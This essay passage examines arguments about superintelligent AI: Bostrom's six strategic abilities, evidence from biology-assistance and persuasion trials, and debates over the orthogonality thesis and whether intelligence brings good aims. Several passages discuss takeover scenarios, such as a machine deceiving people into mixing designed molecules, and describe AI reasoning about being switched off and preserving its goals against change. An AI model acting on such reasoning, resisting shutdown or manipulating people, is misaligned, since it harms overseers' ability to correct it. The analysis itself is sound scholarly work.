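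The third step assumes that the same cause would have the same effect, although the two cases differ. Gorillas didn't design people, couldn't test them beforehand and had no way to switch them off. Bostrom accepts that building the machines ourselves is an advantage, though he thinks controlling them would still be difficult.

Notes from the Circus objects that the gorilla comparison makes listeners picture being helpless without showing which capacities would make us so. The objection is fair against the comparison on its own, but Bostrom's book does name some capacities.

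### Bostrom's six abilities

Bostrom doesn't think we could infer how powerful a machine would be from its test score. If we learned that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, he writes, we would have no idea what it could do, because it might be only a bundle of programs for solving test questions. He therefore lists six tasks that would matter in a struggle for power and calls a great enough ability at any of them a "superpower".

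| Ability | What it involves | What it could bring |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming and research into better thinking | Greater intelligence, and through it the other abilities |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting and setting priorities | Success in distant goals, even against intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people | Human helpers, and influence over states and organisations |
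| Hacking | Finding and using security flaws | Computing power, money and control of infrastructure |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technologies | Weapons, surveillance and space colonies |
| Economic productivity | Doing intellectual work that people pay for | Money to buy influence, services and hardware |

The list improves the argument because we can test each ability separately. It also shows how one ability could lead to another. A machine good only at persuasion might persuade AI researchers to improve it, and one good at earning money could hire them. Bostrom thinks a full superintelligence would have all six abilities, but he allows that a lesser system might do an enormous amount of paid work and still be poor at strategy.

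The abilities don't guarantee the results in the last column. A weapon design, for example, does no harm until someone builds the weapon. Bostrom replies that one willing human helper would probably be enough to start with. He describes a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which a machine orders specially designed molecules from laboratories and gets someone to mix them, through payment or deception. He says the plan needs only human intelligence apart from the science, which may be true, but many plans with that requirement fail.

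Power also depends on opposition. According to Bostrom, a machine above some minimum level could acquire the abilities it lacked if it had no intelligent opponents, but against opponents its relative strength would matter. Similarly, a farmer with ordinary skills could eventually learn to cultivate a whole empty island, but if other people wanted the land, his success would depend on how his skills and resources compared with theirs. The machine's opponents would include people, who already have armies, money and other AI systems.

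### What made people powerful

Human power has grown enormously while human brains have hardly changed, which is a problem for the second step of the analogy. For most of our species' history, the fate of the gorillas didn't depend on us. Bostrom cites Hanson's estimates that the world economy took 224,000 years to double in size among hunter-gatherers, 909 years in farming societies and 6.3 years in industrial ones. The industrial economy therefore grew about 144 times as fast as the farming economy, but nobody thinks human intelligence increased by a similar factor.

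The main changes were in what people knew and how they worked together. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018), a paper on the philosophical assumptions behind Bostrom's argument, separates intelligence, the mental capacity of an individual, from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems with aids such as tools. In these terms, the farmers and the factory workers differed in techne.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their success more to culture, meaning the skills and knowledge they learn from one another, than to individual cleverness. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who crossed Australia in 1861 and ran out of food on the way back. The local Yandruwandha people ate flour made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers made this flour too but left out steps that made it safe,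 and they wasted away while eating plenty of it. The only survivor of the group lived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The Yandruwandha had learned a method worked out by earlier generations, so they didn't have to be cleverer than Burke to eat nardoo safely.

Henrich also imagines two groups, the Geniuses and the Butterflies. A Genius invents a certain useful device once in ten lifetimes, and a Butterfly only once in a thousand. But each Genius has one friend to learn from, while each Butterfly has ten, and there is a 50 per cent chance of learning the device from any friend who has it. If a is the chance of inventing it alone and k is the number of friends, the share of the group that ends up with the device, p, satisfies:

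p = 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − p/2)^k

About 18 per cent of the Geniuses end up with the device, compared with 99.9 per cent of the Butterflies. This shows how much connections can matter, but it doesn't show that intelligence is unimportant. Geniuses with ten friends each would spread the device as well as the Butterflies do and invent new ones a hundred times as often.

### Apes and small children

In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as finding a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. The other six were social, such as learning a solution by watching someone or working out what a person was trying to do. The average scores were:

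| | Physical tasks | Social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68 per cent | 74 per cent |
| Chimpanzees | 68 per cent | 36 per cent |
| Orangutans | 59 per cent | 33 per cent |

The children beat the chimpanzees only on the social tasks, which fits the view that people are especially good at learning from each other. If people simply had more general intelligence than other apes, we would expect the children to have done better on both kinds of task.

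The comparison has weaknesses. The experimenters were human, so the apes had to understand a member of another species, which probably mattered most in the social tasks. The children's brains also had years left to grow. A ten-year-old would do much better than a chimpanzee on the physical tasks, but it would be hard to say how much of her lead came from her brain and how much from what other people had taught her.

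Culture isn't the whole explanation either. In 1931 psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee called Gua alongside their baby son, and continued for nine months. Gua learned to respond to dozens of phrases, but she never spoke. She was surrounded by human culture and could absorb only a little of it, so some difference between human and chimpanzee brains must matter.

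### Whether culture weakens the analogy

Some critics use the importance of culture to argue that a very intelligent machine wouldn't be very powerful. In a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, Chollet wrote that "a smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape". He added that people with exceptionally high IQs don't have exceptional control over the world. Awret reports that in the symposium on Chalmers's paper, the AI researcher Francis Heylighen argued that a brain can't be separated from its surroundings, so a machine confined to a virtual world would be much less capable. Hanson wanted researchers to track collective achievements instead of the abilities of individual systems.

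A participant in *Superintelligence 8*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on these abilities, raised a related objection. Bostrom says that people pass on culture well because they are more intelligent than other animals. The participant asked why we should attribute this to general intelligence, when the cause might be specific improvements in storing and communicating information. Herrmann's results give this suggestion some support. If the suggestion is right, a machine could reason far better than we do and still lack the abilities to store and communicate information that made us powerful.

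But machines are already good at storing and communicating information, as Yudkowsky points out in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute where he works. An engineer spends twenty years learning her profession, and her children have to start from the beginning. If one copy of a program learns something, its developers can give the improved version to every user. In Henrich's example, this would be like having thousands of friends and learning from each of them almost without fail. So if culture and cooperation made people powerful, the analogy with gorillas may be stronger than it seemed, because machines could have more of both.

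However, a thousand copies of one program may all make the same mistake, while a thousand engineers with different training are more likely to include someone who notices it.

Yudkowsky also argues that human groups are easier to beat than their size suggests. In 1999 Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people, who discussed their moves online with help from four strong players and then voted. Yudkowsky infers that human brains combine badly because speech is slow. The example is weaker than it looks, because Kasparov also drew on other people's knowledge of chess, which he had learned from books and coaches.

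AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that used no human games, is a better example. After playing against itself for three days, it surpassed all human players of Go, so a single program did without the knowledge that people had accumulated over many centuries. It could do this because millions of games of Go can be played entirely inside a computer, but it couldn't have learned surgery in the same way.

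Yudkowsky has a good reply to Chollet's point about people with high IQs. Their brains differ only slightly from everyone else's, so we can learn little from their lives about what a much larger difference would do. Similarly, the fact that the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets doesn't show that people can't reach the moon. But while this reply rebuts an argument against powerful machines, it doesn't show how powerful they would be.

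### Games and proofs

How much power extra intelligence brings depends on the task. In chess and Go, both players can see everything on the board, the rules never change, and players can practice almost without limit, so greater skill very reliably leads to more wins. But even in chess the starting position matters. The best programs beat every grandmaster in an even game, yet a grandmaster would expect to win a slow game against a program that started without its queen.

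Proving a theorem requires no laboratory and involves no opponent, and a computer can often check the proof. AI has progressed very fast in mathematics, as GPT-5's full marks in the subject and OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026 show. But GPT-5 still scored zero for storing new memories, so mathematical ability can improve greatly while another ability does not. A proof also brings power only when somebody uses it, for instance to break a code or design an engine.

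### Novices in a laboratory

Mistakes are much harder to recover from in laboratory work, where cells take days to grow and one careless movement can ruin an experiment even when the plan is correct. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much language models helped 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks, which together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading language models, and 76 to use the internet without such models.

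The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). These numbers are too small to show much. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

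Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned. They estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models probably helped a little and almost certainly didn't triple the success rate.

Leading models had already outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, so the trial shows that inferring practical power from test scores can be misleading. The models fell short partly because they often suggested the wrong DNA sequences or materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The trial also casts some doubt on Bostrom's suggestion that one willing helper would be enough, at least if the helper is untrained and the work is delicate. But it tested models from mid-2025, which are now more than a year old, and a machine with money could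 hire trained biologists.

### Persuading strangers

The outcome of a political contest depends on what other people choose to do, and some of them are working against you. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues studied persuasion, one part of such contests, in 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In the first three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted for about 14 minutes with a persuader, without being told whether it was a person or an AI, and rated the proposal again. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000.

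The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved people's ratings, compared with a chat unrelated to politics, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
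| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage in the debates seems to have come mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones did. On Chalmers's view, running faster doesn't make a system more intelligent, but here it made the AI more persuasive. Predicting a machine's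 power therefore requires considering its speed as well as its intelligence.

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

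Holding many conversations at once could partly make up for this. A million 14-minute conversations would take about 233,000 hours, which is a year's work for more than a hundred people, but a company with enough computers could run them all in a day. The company would still have to find a million people willing to talk for that long, and Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants.

The experiments also had nobody arguing the other side. In an election, both campaigns might use equally persuasive machines, and much of the effect could cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that power might then go to the companies that control the models, since they could decide which positions the models argue for. In that case, the machines' intelligence would give power to their owners without giving the machines any.

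### Two opposite errors

People often wrongly infer that a machine would have a particular ability just because it is more intelligent than humans. They might say, for example, that a superintelligent machine could talk anybody into anything, or cure cancer in a week. The same reasoning would imply that it could forecast next year's weather day by day, which no intelligence can do. In Hackenburg's experiments, AI persuaded 48 per cent of the people who had opposed a proposal and failed to persuade the rest. To check a claim about what a superintelligent machine could do, we can ask what information, materials, time and cooperation it would need, and how it would get them.

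The opposite error is to conclude that a machine couldn't do something because we can't picture how it would. Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in 1517. The machine compresses a gas, which makes it hot, lets the heat escape outside, and then lets the gas expand, which makes it cold. Nobody in 1517 knew how pressure affects temperature, so the person couldn't have recognised the design as a way to cool a house. A critic who finds a flaw in Yudkowsky's plan with the molecules has refuted only that plan, and a more intelligent machine might think of a better one.

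We can sometimes predict a result without knowing how it will come about. I can't guess the moves a chess program will make against me, but I can be confident that it will win because it has beaten thousands of better players. No machine has a similar record of taking power from people who are trying to stop it, so a prediction that one would succeed deserves much less confidence. Saying that its method would be beyond our understanding doesn't show that the method would work, since an inventor in 1517 could have produced a baffling design for an impossible machine, such as one that runs for ever without fuel.

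## Asking whether greater intelligence brings better aims

A powerful machine's actions would depend on its aims. Many people expect a machine far more intelligent than us to have better aims than ours. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that better performance would also make AI systems more moral. Whether that assumption is right depends first on what "intelligence" means, and then on a dispute about reason among eighteenth-century philosophers.

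### Skill at finding means

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The name comes from the axes of a graph, which are orthogonal (at right angles), so a point's position on one does not determine its position on the other. On this view, a superintelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on an island, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

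On this definition the thesis follows easily, because the same skill can serve opposite goals. A doctor and a poisoner both need to know which dose of a drug is fatal. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* argues for a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with almost any goal can exist. One of his examples is AIXI, the imaginary agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure. AIXI pursues whatever earns it rewards, so changing the rewards would change what it pursues without making it less intelligent.

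Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a very complicated goal, and an intelligent machine with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic because it completely separates intelligence from values. In organisms the two evolved together, since what an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive. This is a good reason to expect evolved creatures to have some values, but those values needn't be good. For example, cats learn to catch birds because they need food, even though this harms the birds. The argument also has little bearing on machines that engineers build without using evolution.

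The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for arguing for this modest claim and then writing as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. Goertzel makes a similar complaint about Bostrom and Yudkowsky. A pack of cards can be in any order, but a new pack is nearly always sorted because the manufacturer sorts it. Engineers don't choose an AI's goals at random either, and Bostrom notes that a machine copied from a human brain might inherit human motives. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a version of the thesis that is hard to deny: great skill at finding ways to achieve goals doesn't guarantee any particular final goal.

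If intelligence also includes judging which goals are worth pursuing, the orthogonality thesis no longer follows. A machine that turned the world into paperclips would then have failed at something intelligence requires.

### Müller and Cannon's objection

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for catastrophe relies on both meanings. It combines two arguments. The first is about how capable machines will become:

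1. Engineers will probably build machines with roughly human intelligence.
2. These machines will improve themselves, or design better ones, until some greatly exceed people in virtually all domains.
3. People won't be able to control such machines.

The second is about what they will want:

1. Intelligence is skill at finding means to a goal.
2. This skill can serve any goal.
3. So a machine can have any goal, however intelligent it is.

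Müller and Cannon argue that we can't combine the two arguments to conclude that a superintelligent machine could have a goal that leads to human extinction and that nobody could stop it, because the arguments use "intelligence" in different senses. In the first, it means general intelligence like ours, only more of it. People can ask whether a goal is worth pursuing, so a machine that exceeds them in virtually all domains should be able to ask this too. In the second, it means only instrumental intelligence, the skill of serving a given goal. Müller and Cannon accept each argument's conclusion when "intelligence" is read in that argument's sense.

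Even if any level of instrumental intelligence can go with any aim, it doesn't follow that any level of general intelligence can, although general intelligence includes the instrumental kind. Similarly, economics includes arithmetic, and any level of skill at arithmetic can go with any opinion about taxes, but it doesn't follow that any level of skill at economics can.

Müller and Cannon try to repair the case by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If the word means general intelligence in both arguments, the second becomes doubtful, because people do reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result. If it means instrumental intelligence in both, the first becomes doubtful. AlphaGo plays Go better than any person, but it is no threat because it deals only with the board. To become dangerous, it would have to understand its situation more broadly and realise, for example,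 that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could think of this couldn't also think that some things matter more than winning at Go, and they find it arbitrary to allow the first thought but not the second.

They don't conclude that such machines are safe. They say a very capable instrumental system could still do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

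### Reflecting on a goal without giving it up

The best reply comes from the mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He accepts that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, and thinks it sometimes would. But it would need a standard for judging whether another goal was better. If its final goal is to make paperclips, it will compare goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and its current goal will usually come out ahead.

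People sometimes reason in the same way. Suppose a doctor offers a father a pill that would make him stop caring about his daughter and care only about stamps. He can understand the offer perfectly, and may even believe the pill would make him happier. He refuses because he judges the pill by what he cares about now.

This gives Häggström an answer to the charge of arbitrariness. A machine could consider both of the thoughts about Go without accepting both. Greater intelligence makes some thoughts harder to accept, such as the thought that the moon is made of green cheese. The machine will accept that it can't win if someone turns it off, because that is true. It will reject the claim that something matters more than winning if "matters more" means "leads to more wins", because the claim is then false.

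In exceptional cases, an agent may have reason to change its final goal. Häggström imagines a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. A more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine starts to care about ecosystems, and promises 10^17 paperclips if it does. The first machine gives up its goal because doing so produces more paperclips. Bostrom adds that an agent might make keeping its promises a final goal so that others would trust it. In neither case has the agent discovered that its old goal was bad.

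The reply shows that a machine that can reflect on its goals won't necessarily improve them. The reply is less successful as a prediction, because it assumes that the machine has a single, clear and stable final goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't work out that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that reached this conclusion would never have had paperclips as its final goal, and he later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular.

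Häggström suggests that people change their goals partly because they are confused about what they want, while the machine is merely steadfast. His example of human steadfastness is a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose. But people also change their goals because they have conflicting ones or only a vague idea of what they are after. A machine might be in the same position.

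### Goals that a machine has to work out

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues from the example of a company that tells a machine to make as many paperclips as possible. The instruction leaves open whether staples count, whether clips 20 nanometres long count, and whether clips count if nobody is left to use them. Programmers couldn't settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal was.

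It is puzzling how a machine could learn a new goal, because learning requires a standard of success. If the machine changes its goal for a reason, that reason seems to depend on a deeper goal, which was its real goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. His solution is coherence, in which the machine adjusts its goals and beliefs until they fit together. When Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, comes to value company over cash, we think he has done more than find a better way to get what he always wanted.

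Petersen then argues that coherence would lead the machine towards ethics. A program that can be copied has no sharp boundary between its own future and that of its copies, so it would have to treat its goals as part of a chain that runs through many systems. The chain also extends back to the people who designed it and their reasons for wanting paperclips, and from them to everyone else. A machine that tried to fit all these goals together would be doing something very like ethical reasoning.

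The early steps are plausible, but the later ones are much less so. A machine can understand why its designers wanted paperclips without wanting what they wanted, just as children often know what their parents hoped for and do something else. Petersen also admits that a goal might be simple enough to specify completely, such as making as many objects as possible of an exact alloy, shape and size. He puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. His argument combines roughly six claims, and that is about the chance that all six would be true if each independently had an 82 per cent chance.

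### Hume and Kant

Chalmers traces the disagreement behind these arguments to David Hume and Immanuel Kant. On the Humean view, reason can find the best way to get what one wants but can't determine what to want, so a system could have any values, however intelligent and rational it was. On the Kantian view, some values are more rational than others. Kant also held that a fully rational being would be fully moral. Chalmers says that if Kant was right, and if greater intelligence brings greater rationality, we could expect an intelligence explosion to bring a "morality explosion".

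Kant's argument about false promises shows how reason might produce a moral conclusion. Someone who borrows money without intending to repay it relies on people believing promises. If everybody made false promises, nobody would believe them, and he couldn't borrow money this way. So the borrower can't consistently want everyone to act as he does. A Humean can accept all of this and reply that the borrower only wants the money and doesn't want everyone to act as he does.

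One way to test the Kantian view is to look for a goal that reason alone rules out. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday. Bostrom replies that this preference may be irrational, but that the man could still be excellent at planning, and therefore intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

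The philosopher Sharon Street pointed out a practical problem for someone like this, whom she calls Hortense. When Tuesday comes it is no longer in the future, so Hortense will be horrified and cancel the operation. To carry out her plan, she might have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen concludes that Hortense is both odd and bad at planning. That seems right, but the argument rules out only goals that conflict with one another or change from day to day. It does not rule out a machine that wants paperclips every day, or the coherent Caligula imagined by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who seeks to cause as much suffering as he can.

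Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain. A 2015 essay on the Oxford University Press blog adds that even if Kant was right about rational agents with conscious goals and plans, a machine might be extremely effective without such goals or plans. Chalmers also notes that if reason can overturn values, as the Kantian view holds, a more intelligent machine might reject the good values we gave it.

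Some people reject Kant because they think no goal is objectively better than another. Müller and Cannon consider this view as another way to defend the orthogonality thesis, but object that anyone who holds it could call human extinction bad only by their own standards, and couldn't discuss it with anyone who disagreed. Häggström doubts that there are objective moral truths, but replies that he still argues about ethics almost every day.

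### Knowing what is right without caring

Even if there are moral facts and a machine could discover them, it might not act on them. Internalism is the view that a sincere moral judgement always brings some motivation to act on it. Those who reject it think someone could know that stealing is wrong and feel no reluctance to steal.

According to Häggström, intelligence alone would make a machine moral only if an objectively correct morality existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn it, and knowing it compelled the agent to follow it. He calls this combination a tall order, since philosophers dispute all three conditions.

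Ordinary internalism isn't strong enough for the third part. Most smokers who believe they should stop have some motivation to stop, but many keep smoking because they want a cigarette more. Bostrom similarly says that the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on Hume, because even if moral beliefs can motivate an agent, a strong enough desire for something else could outweigh them. A machine that was very good at planning might also lack the ability to grasp moral facts fully. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, likewise argues that people who infer good goals from internalism misunderstand what it implies.

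Müller and Cannon reply that anyone who assumes a machine would know what is right but not care about it has to defend that assumption, and no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. This is a fair point about the argument's structure. But a warning about risk requires only that such a machine be possible, and anyone who says it is impossible has at least as much to prove.

Human history gives some support to the idea that intelligence and good values go together. Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the twentieth century's great scientists supported the Nazis. This is weak evidence, because many of those scientists were Jewish or had other reasons to oppose the Nazis unrelated to intelligence. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who had both won the Nobel Prize in Physics, supported Hitler enthusiastically. Even a strong correlation among people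 might depend on sympathies and upbringing that a machine wouldn't share.

Some philosophers appeal to current AI systems instead. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argue that language models show a high degree of moral understanding and so are much less likely to exploit a badly worded instruction. This counts against stories in which a brilliant machine takes a careless request literally, but it is weaker evidence that intelligence brings good aims, because developers train these models to behave well. The same paper accepts that a system's goals may go wrong to some degree in unfamiliar situations. Dung, by contrast, thinks current AI research gives further reasons to expect that a superintelligence could have bad goals.

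Even a machine with better aims might not be good for us. In his 2014 book, Bostrom considers the possibility that morality requires producing as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligent machine that followed this morality might turn all available matter, including us, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure. He suggests a compromise in which the machine would leave the Milky Way to people and use the other galaxies.

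### Empathy and wisdom

So far "intelligence" has mostly meant reasoning and planning. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, the philosopher Pearce (2012) argues that this meaning is too narrow. He calls IQ tests "mind-blind" because they don't measure how well someone understands other minds, and he argues that intelligence should also include the ability to tell what matters from what is trivial.

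Pearce considers the objection that some sociopaths do well on IQ tests and know that their victims suffer, but don't care. He answers that they understand the suffering only in part. His model of full understanding is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which someone who sees another person get hurt feels something like the pain. He argues that a mind that felt everybody's pain as its own couldn't casually hurt anyone. But he doesn't claim that such a mind would be especially friendly to humans, since it might object to how we treat animals.

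Understanding other people is a large part of human intelligence. But understanding in the ordinary sense helps a confidence trickster as much as a nurse, so counting it as part of intelligence doesn't imply that greater intelligence brings greater kindness. Sharing someone's pain is different, though even that doesn't always lead to help, since people who find it painful to see a beggar sometimes cross the road to avoid the sight.

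Bai Tongdong, a philosopher at Fudan University, distinguishes excelling at a task from choosing which tasks are worth doing, according to City News Service's *Who Defines Reality*. AlphaGo mastered Go but did not decide that the game was worth playing. In an example from Müller and Cannon, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the child's enjoyment matters more than winning, and lose on purpose.

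Bai draws on the Confucian philosopher Mencius, who thought that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion. Bai proposes a "Mencian test" of whether a machine can recognise suffering and respond with compassion. He also asks whether a machine that responded perfectly would have moral intelligence or only a convincing imitation of it. Someone who wants to predict what the machine will do mainly needs to know whether it would respond the same way when compassion conflicted with its other goals.

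Choosing a task often means choosing how to reach a goal. A manager who drops one product to work on another may be deciding what will make the most money, and a machine with a fixed final goal could make that choice very well. Bai's distinction goes beyond the choice of means when someone asks whether making money is worth it at all. But answering that question requires a standard for comparing final goals, and Humeans and Kantians disagree about whether reason can supply one.

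If we call a machine superintelligent only when it is wise and compassionate as well as far better than us at science, planning and persuasion, then superintelligent machines will have good aims by definition. A machine with all the other abilities but no compassion would not count as superintelligent, but it would be just as possible and just as dangerous as before. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) avoids this problem by using "intelligence" for the pursuit of a goal and "wisdom" for judging whether the goal deserves to be pursued. It rejects the idea that wisdom is only intelligence with more computing power and better data.

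Widening the definition of intelligence would do more than rename the problem if nothing could become extremely good at planning without also becoming wise. Müller and Cannon ask where to draw the line, which suggests one way this could happen. A planner that has to consider everything relevant to its goal may also have to understand ethics. But it would use that understanding mainly to predict people's behavior, which it can do without sharing any of their values.
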